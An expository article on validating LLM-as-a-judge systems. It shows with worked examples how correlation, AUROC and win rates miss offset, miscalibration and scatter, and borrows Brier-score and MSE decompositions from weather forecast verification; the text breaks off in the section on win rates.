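# What correlation, AUROC and win rates miss when AI judges are validated: calibration, offset and scatter

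## Automated judges and the numbers used to validate them

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores other models' outputs, marks them pass or fail, or compares them. Developers use these judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because older automatic metrics, which mostly count the words a text shares with a reference text, work poorly on essays, advice or open conversation. A judge can be wrong, so its users normally check it first by having it label a sample of outputs that people have also labelled. One number, often a correlation coefficient, then summarises how well the two sets of labels match.

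A judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores and still be far off. If human graders give five answers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 points out of ten, and a judge gives the same answers 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10, the correlation is exactly 1 because the order and the gaps are the same, yet every judge score is two points too high. This doesn't affect which answer comes out best, but it raises the number of answers that score at least 6 from two to four. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) points to this kind of case in arguing that correlation alone cannot validate a judge.

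For every metric in common use, we therefore need to know which parts of a judge's error it leaves out and what goes wrong as a result. Meteorologists faced the same problem with weather forecasts. *Forecast verification*, an online guide to their methods, separates association (how closely forecasts and outcomes rise and fall together) from the difference between the average forecast and the average outcome, which forecasters call bias. "Offset" is a clearer word here, since people who study LLM judges also use "bias" for a preference for long answers or for whichever answer comes first.

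### What a judge returns

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to grade other chatbots' answers in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, which gave the practice its usual name, LLM-as-a-judge. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the evaluation as whatever the model generates from the item under review combined with a context, usually a prompt template. A small change in the prompt's wording can change the judgment, so a validation result applies only to the model and prompt that were tested together.

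Most judges return a score. The prompt specifies a scale, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 100, and often includes a rubric that describes what earns each score. A score between 0 and 1 can also represent a probability. If 0.7 means a 70 percent chance that the answer is correct, one can check whether about 70 percent of answers with that score are correct.

Other judges give a pass/fail verdict, for instance on whether an article supports a given sentence. A judge can also give a preference between two answers to the same question, picking the better one or declaring a tie.

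Scores can easily be converted into verdicts by applying a cut-off, or into preferences by comparing two scores. Zheng and colleagues used the second method to compare GPT-4's single-answer grades with human votes. Verdicts and preferences cannot be converted back into scores. A judge can prefer answer A to answer B when both are excellent or when both are useless. Many preferences together can place systems on a relative scale, but the scale has no fixed point that marks an acceptable answer. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, uses scores partly for this reason and partly because some open-ended tasks have no second answer to compare.

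### What people do with the output

The most familiar use of AI judges is ranking systems. On MT-bench, a set of 80 two-part questions, GPT-4 grades each of a model's 160 answers out of ten, and the average grade determines the model's rank. If the judge chooses between models' answers instead of grading them, each model's share of wins determines its rank. Either way, the reader wants to know which system is better, so an error that raises every system equally doesn't matter.

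Reporting a pass rate requires more of a judge, because the rate itself is the result. A developer may report that an assistant resolved 85 percent of support requests correctly, or that 3 percent of attempts to provoke a chatbot drew a toxic reply. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call estimating such a rate "prevalence estimation" and measure the judge's error as the rate according to the judge minus the rate according to people.

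Some users act on each output separately, depending on whether its score passes a threshold. A content filter, for example, blocks any text whose toxicity score is above a cut-off. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes tests in which an agent passes a task only if its combined grader scores reach a set level. For these uses, the judge's score and the human score need to fall on the same side of the threshold, so a half-point error matters only if it moves the judge's score across it.

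The judge's score can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, a training method that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent. For arithmetic or code, a program can determine the reward by checking the answer or running tests. *Judging the Judges* (2026) notes that medicine and science offer no such check for open-ended answers, and that developers there use a judge with a rubric instead. In *Autorubric* (2026), for example, training used 402 prompts, each with about seven yes/no criteria that experts had written. A Gemini model scored each response on those criteria, and the normalised score was the reward.

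One judge often does several of these jobs. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a feature the company is phasing out, describes a model grader that returns a number within a chosen range, accepts a pass threshold, and provides the reward when a developer fine-tunes a model. The documentation tells developers to test a new grader by verifying that it ranks answers in the same order as their experts do. That test is sensible for a ranking, but the judge that adds two points to everything would pass it and then put weak answers over the pass threshold.

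### How validation works

Guerdan and colleagues describe the usual procedure. Evaluators have several people rate each output in a collection, then merge those ratings into a single "gold label" per output, for example by averaging or by taking the most frequent answer. The judge rates the same outputs, and the evaluators measure how closely its ratings match the gold labels. Han and colleagues followed this procedure on 1,994 answers to questions about documents, with three expert annotators for each answer.

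To interpret the resulting number, researchers can compare it with a fixed cut-off or with the level of agreement between people. Han and colleagues required a correlation of at least 0.80 before examining a judge further. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) instead had five experts label the same items, then compared the judge's agreement with humans to the range of agreement across the ten pairs of experts.

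Evaluators also have to choose which measure to compute. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical applications, focuses on agreement rate, Cohen's kappa and correlation because studies report them widely. Dev and colleagues used a normalised mean absolute error. The same judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### The metrics, with small examples

A second judge, for comparison with the generous one, scores the five answers 2, 5, 4, 6 and 8, where the humans gave 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. It matches the humans on three answers and is one point off on the other two, which it puts in the wrong order. In the formulas, x is the judge's score, y is the human score, n is the number of items, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of x and y.

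Pearson's correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

Pearson's correlation runs from −1 (a falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a rising line). Spearman's correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so any relation that always rises scores 1, whether straight or curved. For the second judge, comparing the ranks 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 with 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 gives 0.9. To compute Kendall's correlation, one counts the pairs of answers that the judge and humans put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs. Five answers make ten pairs, and the second judge reverses one of them, so the result is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Both rank measures need an adjustment when scores tie.

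AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) suits cases where humans mark each answer pass or fail and the judge gives it a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen passed answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. If the judge scores two passed answers 8 and 5 and two failed answers 6 and 3, the passed answer scores higher in three of the four possible pass-fail pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average.

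A win rate is the share of head-to-head comparisons in which one system's output is preferred to another's. Evaluators may drop ties or count them as half a win, which can change the figure. A win rate describes a system, so it is evidence about a judge only when someone compares the judge's win rates with those from people.

Percent agreement, or exact match, is the number of items with identical labels divided by n. It looks good whenever one label dominates, because two raters who both say "pass" nearly all the time will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

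κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*Forecast verification* illustrates the size of the correction for chance with a made-up year of rain forecasts. The forecasts are right on 82 rainy days and 222 dry ones, or 304 days out of 365 (83 percent). The year has 260 dry days, and the forecasters predicted 245. Random forecasts with the same totals would have been right on about 209 days, so kappa is (304 − 209)/(365 − 209), or 0.61. Meteorologists call this the Heidke skill score. For scores on an ordered scale, a weighted version penalizes a miss by one level less than a miss by three. Some surveys, including that of Gu and colleagues, list kappa with the correlations. This is imprecise, because kappa compares the labels themselves and a constant shift can lower it sharply.

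The remaining metrics measure the size of a judge's errors. Mean absolute error is the average size of the errors, Σ|x − y|/n. Mean squared error, Σ(x − y)²/n, squares each error before averaging, so one error of three points counts as much as nine errors of one point. The Brier score is the mean squared error between predicted probabilities and actual outcomes, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The best possible score is 0. A judge that gives an answer a 70 percent chance of being correct scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is correct and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is not.

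| Metric | Judge that adds two points | Judge that swaps two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Kendall correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Percent agreement | 0% | 60% |
| Cohen's kappa (unweighted) | −0.14 | 0.50 |
| Mean absolute error | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Mean squared error | 4.0 | 0.4 |

Choosing a judge by any of the three correlations selects the one that is never right, while choosing by any of the other four metrics selects the one that is right three times in five.

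### Noise on both sides

A judge may return different scores when it grades the same answer twice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, define test–retest reliability as a judge's agreement with itself over repeated runs. "Repeatability" is a less ambiguous name, because forecasters use "reliability" to mean the match between a stated probability and the observed frequency. A repeatable judge can still be wrong. The generous judge above, for example, might well add its two points every time.

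The human labels are also noisy, although the formulas treat them as the truth. When Zheng and colleagues asked people with expert-level training to compare chatbot answers, two of them picked the same answer about 81 percent of the time, excluding ties. According to *Forecast verification*, weather forecasters can usually ignore the errors in their rain gauges, provided those errors are much smaller than the errors in the forecasts. Human ratings of text often don't meet that condition, because disagreement on about one vote in five is not small compared with the error rate one would hope for in a good judge.

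Some of the disagreement is error, as when a rater gets tired or misreads an answer, and averaging over more raters per item removes much of it. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish two other sources that adding raters does not remove. People may interpret the question differently, as when a remark is offensive in one culture and harmless in another. A form that permits only "yes" or "no" also forces a choice on raters who find both answers reasonable. Such items may have no true label, and a hundred extra raters would only give a better estimate of how many people in that group choose "yes" on that form.

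Test designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing tasks on which two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict, as Anthropic recommends. But Anthropic also observes that experts may disagree about whether a research summary is comprehensive. When experts disagree, any figure for a judge's error depends on who did the labelling. A judge that scores two points above one panel of graders might match a more lenient panel exactly.

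## Theory: how forecast verification splits error into parts

Since the 1960s meteorologists have broken a forecaster's total error into parts that have different causes and different remedies. They usually start from the Brier score, which in symbols is:

BS = (1/N) Σ(f − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, f is the probability the forecaster gave on one occasion, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. f̄ is the average forecast, and ō is the share of occasions on which the event happened.

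### Sorting occasions by forecast

The meteorologist Frederick Sanders was apparently the first to split the score, in 1963, according to the psychologist Yates (1982), in *External Correspondence*. Sanders put all the occasions with the same forecast into one group, such as all the days with a 30 percent chance of rain. For group k, let n_k be the number of days, f_k the forecast they share, and ō_k the fraction of those days on which it rained. Then:

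BS = (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − ō_k)² + (1/N) Σ n_k ō_k(1 − ō_k)

The first term is the calibration error. It is zero if every forecast equals the frequency of rain in its group. The second term measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group, and it is zero only if every group is entirely wet or entirely dry.

How mixed the groups are depends on the climate as well as on the forecaster. Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, separated the two influences in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

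BS = ō(1 − ō) + (1/N) Σ n_k(f_k − ō_k)² − (1/N) Σ n_k(ō_k − ō)²

The Brier score equals the outcome variance plus the calibration error minus the resolution. The outcome variance, ō(1 − ō), is the score of someone who forecasts the overall frequency of rain, ō, every day. Resolution measures how much the frequency of rain differs between groups. It is subtracted because a forecaster who can tell wetter days from drier ones should get a lower (better) score.

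Suppose a forecaster covers 20 days, eight of them rainy:

| Forecast | Days | Days with rain | Share with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| 70% | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 80% |

- Outcome variance: 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.240
- Calibration error: (10 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.1² + 5 × 0.1²)/20 = 0.025
- Resolution: (10 × 0.3² + 5 × 0.2² + 5 × 0.4²)/20 = 0.095
- Brier score: 0.240 + 0.025 − 0.095 = 0.170

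Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives these terms a practical meaning. Replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain in its group changes 30, 70 and 90 percent to 10, 60 and 80 percent, and lowers the Brier score from 0.170 to 0.145. This improvement of 0.025 equals the calibration error. The constant forecast scores 0.240, which is 0.095 worse than the relabelled forecasts, and this difference is the resolution. Relabelling can therefore remove calibration error, but it cannot add resolution, which requires better information about the weather.

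Most of the calibration error in this example comes from the offset between the average forecast, which was 55 percent, and the 40 percent of days on which it rained. The offset is 15 percentage points, and its square is 0.0225. Taking 15 points off every forecast would remove nine-tenths of the calibration error. The remaining 0.0025 arises because the forecasts were too high by 20 points in the first group and by only 10 in the others. Yates calls a match between the average forecast and the overall frequency of rain calibration-in-the-large, and a match within each group calibration-in-the-small. He uses the distinction to question a training experiment by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff, in which feedback reduced people's calibration error but left their resolution about the same. The trainees may only have learned to shift all their answers in one direction.

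The outcome variance matters when comparing forecasters who faced different cases. Yates imagines two doctors who estimate patients' chances of having a certain disease. Doctor A has a Brier score of 0.13 and Doctor B has 0.23, so A looks better. But 10 percent of A's patients had the disease, compared with 45 percent of B's. Saying "10 percent" for every patient would have given A a score of 0.09, and saying "45 percent" would have given B 0.2475. Only B did better than the constant forecast.

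Resolution does not depend on the probabilities attached to the groups. In another of Yates's examples, stock prices rise on 20 percent of the occasions when Analyst A gives a 20 percent chance of a rise, and on 70 percent of the occasions when A says 70, so A is perfectly calibrated. When Analyst B says 20 percent, prices always rise, and when B says 70 percent, they never do. B's forecasts are absurd if taken literally, but an investor who had noticed the pattern could make a lot of money by buying when B says 20 percent and selling when B says 70.

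Yates used this example against psychologists who measured calibration and little else. He also cited Sanders's later work on weather forecasts, where calibration error made up a much smaller share of the Brier score than the mixing of outcomes within groups. Forecasts for four days ahead were worse than forecasts for one day ahead largely because they separated the cases less well. People who validate LLM judges by correlation do the opposite and neglect calibration. In Yates's investor example, this is harmless only for someone who has a record of past outcomes and uses it to reinterpret B's forecasts, which are of no value otherwise.

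### Sorting occasions by outcome

Murphy's formula needs groups of identical forecasts. Yates found a split that works even if every forecast is different. It begins with a standard identity for the mean squared difference between two quantities:

BS = s_o² + s_f² + (f̄ − ō)² − 2s_fo

Here s_o² is the outcome variance, s_f² is the variance of the forecasts, and s_fo is their covariance, the average of (f − f̄)(o − ō). The covariance is positive if the forecasts tend to be higher on occasions when the event happens. For a yes/no event it has a simple form:

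s_fo = (f̄₁ − f̄₀) × ō(1 − ō)

where f̄₁ is the average forecast on occasions when the event happened and f̄₀ is the average forecast on occasions when it didn't. Yates regarded the covariance as the heart of forecasting skill. Unlike resolution, it depends on direction: Analyst B's would be negative.

The identity has an awkward feature. Forecast variance raises the score, which seems to recommend giving the same forecast every time, but a constant forecast has no covariance with anything. Yates therefore asked how much variance a forecaster needs in order to achieve a given gap between f̄₁ and f̄₀. The least possible amount is:

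minimum forecast variance = (f̄₁ − f̄₀)² × ō(1 − ō)

A forecaster reaches this minimum by giving exactly f̄₁ whenever the event is going to happen and exactly f̄₀ whenever it isn't. Any variance above the minimum comes from forecasts that differ among occasions with the same outcome. That excess is the scatter, and Yates read it as the forecaster's response to things unrelated to the event. The full decomposition is:

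BS = outcome variance + scatter + minimum forecast variance + squared offset − 2 × covariance

In the rain example, the forecasts averaged 75 percent on rainy days and about 42 percent on dry days, a gap of one-third. The minimum variance is therefore (1/3)² × 0.24 = 0.0267. The forecasts' variance was 0.0675, which leaves 0.0408 of scatter. The covariance is 0.08, which is doubled and subtracted, and the parts add up to the same score as before: 0.2400 + 0.0408 + 0.0267 + 0.0225 − 0.1600 = 0.1700.

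### Thirty-eight people and twenty basketball games

Yates tried the method on 38 students and faculty members from two Michigan universities. Before 20 college basketball games, each person picked the winners and gave a probability, from 50 to 100 percent, that each pick was right. Yates converted the answers into probabilities of a home win. Home teams won 13 of the 20 games, so anyone who gave the home team a 65 percent chance every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine of the 38 did better, and 15 did worse than 0.25, the score for saying 50 percent every time.

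The average offset was −0.138. People gave the home team about a 51 percent chance on average, which amounts to ignoring home advantage. Frequent hedging may explain part of the offset, because Yates also found that people moved towards 50 percent when they felt they knew little about the teams. Their ratings of their own knowledge had almost no relation to their accuracy.

Most of the variation in their forecasts from game to game was also unrelated to who won. On average, a person's forecasts were only 0.074 higher for games the home team won than for games it lost. Perfect foresight would give a difference of 1. The observed differences required an average variance of only 0.0037, but the actual average was 0.0379, more than ten times as much.

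Yates set out the full accounts of three people: the best forecaster, one who ranked just above the median, and the worst.

| Part of the Brier score | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome variance | 0.2275 | 0.2275 | 0.2275 |
| Scatter | 0.0328 | 0.0052 | 0.0918 |
| Minimum forecast variance | 0.0178 | 0.0002 | 0.0013 |
| Squared offset | 0.0254 | 0.0225 | 0.0138 |
| −2 × covariance | −0.1274 | −0.0120 | +0.0342 |
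| Brier score | 0.1762 | 0.2434 | 0.3686 |

(Yates prints 0.0506 as the best forecaster's minimum variance, but that is his total forecast variance. His forecasts were 0.280 higher for home wins than for home losses, and 0.280² × 0.2275 = 0.0178, which makes the column add up apart from rounding.)

The best forecaster had the largest offset of the three, and the worst had the smallest. The best one ranked first because of his covariance, even though his scatter was poor for the group. The middle forecaster could barely tell home wins from home losses, but his forecasts stayed close to his average, so scatter added little to his error. The worst forecaster made bold forecasts that tended slightly toward the wrong outcome.

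These people need different advice. If the middle forecaster had raised all his forecasts by 15 points, his score would have been 0.2209, better than a constant forecast of 65 percent. Removing the offset would have left the worst forecaster at 0.3548, still far worse than a constant forecast of 50 percent. Twenty games is a short record, though, and only four of the 38 people separated wins from losses by an amount that Yates could statistically distinguish from zero. Luck therefore probably explains some of the differences between individuals.

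### Three parts that are never negative

Yates's formula is hard to read as a list of faults, because it subtracts one part and includes another, the minimum variance, that the forecaster needs. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, regroups the same quantities:

BS = (s_f − s_o)² + 2(s_f s_o − s_fo) + (f̄ − ō)²

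The first term, the spread mismatch, is positive if the forecasts and outcomes differ in spread. The second, the covariance deficit, is twice the amount by which the covariance falls short of the largest value possible with those two spreads. Pearson's correlation r is s_fo/(s_f s_o), so the deficit equals 2s_f s_o(1 − r). The third term is the squared offset. None of the three can be negative, so the Brier score is zero only if all three are zero. For the rain forecasts, they are 0.0529, 0.0946 and 0.0225.

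When the correlation is 1, the covariance deficit is zero, but the other two terms can be any size. For instance, the judge that adds two points to every answer has a mean squared error of 4, all of it from squared offset.

A forecaster who can't predict outcomes perfectly should accept some spread mismatch. Hebling Vieira writes that a forecaster should match the variability of the outcomes while keeping the correlation as high as possible, and a perfect forecaster does both. But if the correlation can't exceed some value r between 0 and 1, widening the forecasts toward the spread of the outcomes shrinks the first term and enlarges the second, and the total is smallest when s_f = r × s_o. Rain outcomes, for example, are all 0 or 1, which is as widely spread as they can be. A forecaster who is unsure about tomorrow should stay closer to the middle, which creates some spread mismatch.

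### Scores on a scale

Delong and Wüthrich (2026), in *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination*, extend Murphy's split to predictions of any numerical quantity, such as temperatures, insurance claims or marks out of ten. They measure miscalibration as the distance between the predictions and a calibrated version of them. Their results cover squared error and a wider family of error measures for which the true average is the best prediction.

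For numerical forecasts meteorologists often report skill, the improvement on a simple benchmark. If the benchmark is a constant forecast equal to the average outcome, its mean squared error (MSE) is s_o², and

skill = 1 − MSE/s_o²

A skill of 1 is perfect, and a skill of 0 is no better than the constant. In 1988 Murphy showed how correlation enters this figure:

skill = r² − (r − s_f/s_o)² − ((f̄ − ō)/s_o)²

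The formula comes from writing the MSE as s_f² + s_o² − 2r s_f s_o + (f̄ − ō)², dividing by s_o², subtracting the result from 1, and completing the square. The second term is a penalty for forecasts whose spread is wrong given their correlation with the outcomes, and it is zero when s_f = r × s_o. The third is a penalty for the offset relative to the spread of the outcomes.

Ten temperature forecasts in the guide *Forecast verification* illustrate the formula. They have a correlation of 0.914 with the observed temperatures and are on average 0.8 °C too warm. Their standard deviation is about 5.5 °C, against 7.1 °C for the observations. The skill is therefore 0.836 − 0.020 − 0.013 = 0.803, which means their squared error is about 80 percent lower than the constant forecast's. The squared correlation is close to the skill here because both penalties are small.

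A straight-line correction would remove both penalties. It replaces each forecast f with

ō + r(s_o/s_f)(f − f̄)

and leaves a skill of exactly r². For this reason Murphy and Epstein (1989), in *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification*, interpret a squared correlation as potential skill rather than actual skill. They examined the anomaly correlation, which compares forecast and observed departures from the historical average, for a model that predicted the height of pressure surfaces in the atmosphere one to ten days ahead. After about four days the model's actual skill was considerably below its potential skill. The main reason was that the model kept drawing weather features in full detail when it could no longer predict where they would be. A smoother map would have had less error.

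*Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)*, the World Meteorological Organization's rules for checking seasonal forecasts, uses an expanded version of Murphy's formula that relates the terms to errors in phase (whether the ups and downs come at the right times), in amplitude and in the overall average. If forecasts have the same spread as the observations and no offset, the basic formula reduces to 2r − 1, so the correlation has to exceed about 0.5 before the forecasts beat a constant. The gap between potential and actual skill widens as the correlation falls. At a correlation of 0.9 the potential skill is 0.81 and the actual skill is 0.80. At 0.6 they are 0.36 and 0.20, and at 0.4 they are 0.16 and −0.20.

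Correlation can also rank the worse of two forecasters higher. Suppose both have the best spread for their correlation. One has a correlation of 0.9 and an offset of half a standard deviation of the outcomes, so its skill is 0.81 − 0.25 = 0.56. The other has a correlation of 0.8 and no offset, so its skill is 0.64. Murphy (1995), in *The coefficients of correlation and determination as measures of performance*, concluded that r and r² alone are not enough to draw firm conclusions about how good a forecaster is or which of two is better.

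For an LLM judge, potential skill is the skill the scores would have after correction. Someone has to estimate that correction from human labels and then apply it. The correlation is the same before and after, so it doesn't show whether the scores have been corrected.

Scatter also carries over to scores on a scale. Let x be the judge's score and y the human score, and fit the straight line that best predicts x from y. The slope of the line is r s_x/s_y, so the variance of the values on the line is (r s_x/s_y)² × s_y² = r²s_x². The judge's remaining variance is the scatter:

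scatter = s_x²(1 − r²)

This agrees with Yates's definition. If y can only be 0 or 1, the line runs through the two averages f̄₀ and f̄₁, and r²s_x² is his minimum forecast variance. For the ten temperature forecasts, the scatter is 30.2 × 0.164, or about 4.95 square degrees.

Correlation therefore determines the proportion of a judge's variance that is scatter, but not the amount. With a correlation of 0.9, scatter is 0.76 for a judge whose scores have a variance of 4, and 0.19 for one whose scores have a variance of 1. This scatter may not all come from random judging. A judge that follows the human scores along a curve will show scatter around the straight line. Errors in the human scores also lower r, which makes the judge look more scattered than it is.

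### Limits of the decompositions

Murphy's terms give the Brier score exactly when forecasters choose from a few fixed values, such as 10, 20 and 30 percent. If the forecasts can take any value, analysts usually sort them into bins, and the terms no longer give the exact score. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe show in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* that two more terms are needed: the variance of the forecasts and their covariance with the outcomes, both within bins. They tested this on 4,928 forecasts of whether the sea surface in the equatorial Pacific would be warmer than normal. With few bins, the three usual terms together overshot the true Brier score of 0.19 by up to 25 percent. The calibration error and the resolution both grew as the number of bins increased, so two analysts who bin the same data differently can report different values for each.

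Researchers disagree about where the leftover terms belong. Stephenson and colleagues add them to the resolution, which makes the resolution less sensitive to the number of bins. Siegert's method, which subtracts one Brier score from another, includes them in the calibration error. Two published calibration errors are therefore hard to compare unless both are reported with the bins and method used.

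In small samples, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can show calibration error. A forecaster who says "70 percent" on five days cannot see rain on exactly 70 percent of them, because that would be 3.5 days, and the formula counts the gap as calibration error. In the rain example, a forecaster whose 30, 70 and 90 percent forecasts were exactly right in the long run would on average show a calibration error of 0.0255 over 20 days, so the 0.025 in the example is not evidence of miscalibration.

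Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, show that the standard estimates systematically overstate the calibration error and understate the outcome variance, while the error in the resolution can go in either direction. They offer estimates with smaller biases and prove that no decomposition can be free of bias. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* similarly warns that the usual calculation overstates how good the score could be after recalibration. For example, if every forecast has a bin to itself, recalibration replaces each forecast with its own outcome. This produces a perfect score but doesn't help predict the next case.

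The parts also depend on one another. Yates shows that

calibration error = s_f² + (f̄ − ō)² − 2s_fo + resolution

so calibration error and resolution cannot be treated as separate dials. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, point out a consequence: if two forecasters have the same Brier score on the same questions, neither can be better on both. They also find scatter hard to compare across forecasters, because its value depends on the covariance. The rain example shows how misleading such a comparison can be. Relabelling the forecasts as 10, 60 and 80 percent improves the Brier score but raises the scatter from 0.041 to 0.057, because the new forecasts are further apart. Nor does a better total imply better parts, as Murphy (1996), in *General decompositions of MSE-based skill scores*, warns.

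Squaring can make an offset look trivial. If the average forecast is 50 percent and the event happens 40 percent of the time, the squared offset adds only 0.01 to the Brier score. (Merkle and Hartman get 0.02 because they sum over both possible outcomes.) But the offset is ten percentage points, which may be the most important fact about the forecaster for someone who wants to know how often the event happens. It is better to report the signed offset alongside the squared term.

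Finally, the split depends on whether one sorts the cases by forecast or by outcome. Murphy worked out both versions for skill scores, and Hebling Vieira sets out both for the Brier score. With straight-line relations, the two ways to divide a mean squared error are:

By forecast: MSE = s_o²(1 − r²) + (s_f − r s_o)² + (f̄ − ō)²

By outcome: MSE = s_f²(1 − r²) + (s_o − r s_f)² + (f̄ − ō)²

The ten temperature forecasts have a mean squared error of 10 square degrees. The offset accounts for 0.64 of this, whether the errors are sorted by forecast or by outcome. Sorting by forecast divides the rest into 8.32 for variation in the weather that the forecasts missed and 1.04 for forecasts with the wrong spread. Sorting by outcome divides it into 4.95 for scatter and 4.41 for forecasts that responded too weakly to differences in the actual temperature.

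Which version to use depends on what someone wants to know about an LLM judge. A developer who wants to know what score a human would have given an answer that the judge scored 7 out of 10 should sort by the judge's score. Sorting by the human score suits a researcher who wants to know how the judge scores answers that humans rate 7.

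## Theory: what correlation, AUROC and win rates leave out

Changing a judge's scores in a known way and recomputing a metric can show what the metric leaves out. For example, adding two points to every score changes only the judge's offset. If the metric stays the same, it can't distinguish a judge with that offset from one without it, however large the validation sample.

### Correlations

Replacing every judge score x with a + bx, where b is positive, does not change its Pearson correlation with the human scores. Adding a shifts every score and the average equally, so the distances from the average stay the same. Multiplying by b multiplies both the covariance and the judge's standard deviation by b, and the two factors cancel when the correlation divides one by the other. A judge with a given correlation could therefore have any offset and any spread. Pandit and Schuller (2019), in *Many-to-Many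 Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient and the Mean Square Error*, note that the coefficient does not distinguish a judge whose scores equal the human scores from one whose scores, plotted against them, lie on some other rising line.

Spearman's and Kendall's correlations depend only on order, so they also stay the same under any curved transformation that preserves the order of the scores. Suppose humans score five answers 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, and a judge on a 100-point scale returns the squares: 4, 16, 25, 36 and 64. Both rank correlations are 1. Pearson's is 0.98, although the judge's gap between the top two answers is more than twice its gap between the bottom two, and the humans' gaps were equal.

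Some evaluators compare the judge's order with the human order separately for each task, which leaves out even more. Lyu and Thompson (2026) show in *Right Order, Wrong Scale* that shifting and stretching each task's scores by a different amount can give the task averages any values without changing the order within any task. A bounded scale limits this but does not prevent it. A judge that matches the human order perfectly within each task may therefore be wrong about which tasks an AI system does well.

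### AUROC

AUROC depends only on which score is higher in each pair of one correct and one wrong answer. A strictly increasing transformation of the scores reverses no pair and creates no ties, so AUROC stays the same. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) gives this proof and contrasts AUROC with the Brier score, which can change. For example, a judge that gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two wrong ones 0.2 and 0.1, has an AUROC of 1 and a Brier score of 0.025. Dividing all four probabilities by ten leaves the AUROC at 1 but raises the Brier score to 0.42.

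*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) extends the result to every recalibration that never reverses the order of two scores. This is slightly too strong, because such a recalibration may give different scores the same value. For example, if passed answers score 8 and 5 and failed ones score 6 and 3, merging the 5 and the 6 turns a wrongly ordered pair into a tie and raises the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.875. Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method that fits a rising step function, would merge those two scores. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) states the result with the necessary exception for ties.

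AUROC also leaves out the base rate, the share of answers that deserve to pass. Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, show that AUROC does not depend on this share if the score distributions for good and bad answers each stay the same. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for predicting when language models will fail, counts this as an advantage because it allows comparisons between datasets with different failure rates.

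AUROC does not depend on the share of answers that are good, which is a serious gap for anyone estimating a pass rate. Suppose a judge passes 90 percent of good answers and 10 percent of bad ones. If half the answers are good, it passes 50 percent of all answers, which is the correct rate. If only 1 percent are good, its AUROC is the same, but it passes 10.8 percent, nearly eleven times too many, and about 92 percent of the answers it passes are bad. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) objects to AUROC in medicine on similar grounds, because doctors need thresholds and usable probabilities, and some of their errors do far more harm than others.

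An offset that varies from task to task affects AUROC only if evaluators pool the tasks. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, construct a score that gives failed answers 4 and passed answers 5 on the first task, 8 and 9 on the second, and 12 and 13 on the third. Its AUROC is 1 within each task but only 0.67 in an equal mix of all three, because passed answers on earlier tasks score below failed answers on later ones. A second score with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mix would have the lower AUROC on each task and on every mix of two, but the higher AUROC on the equal mix of three.

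The same reversal happens with real data. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods of estimating a language model's uncertainty, using 11,019 of its answers from four question sets. In 66 of the 595 pairs of methods, one method won on all four sets but lost on some mixture of them. Adjusting each method's scores to have the same distribution on every set removed all 66 reversals. The same arithmetic applies to an LLM judge that is lenient on some tasks and strict on others, although the study tested uncertainty scores and not judges.

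### Win rates

If a judge scores two answers and picks the one with the higher score, any strictly increasing transformation of its scores leaves every verdict the same. A win rate also leaves out the size of each win or loss. Suppose system X beats system Y by one point on three questions and loses by four points on two. X has a win rate of 60 percent, but its average score is one point lower than Y's.

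Nor does a win rate contain an absolute level. Evaluators often turn preferences into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a number θ and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B)

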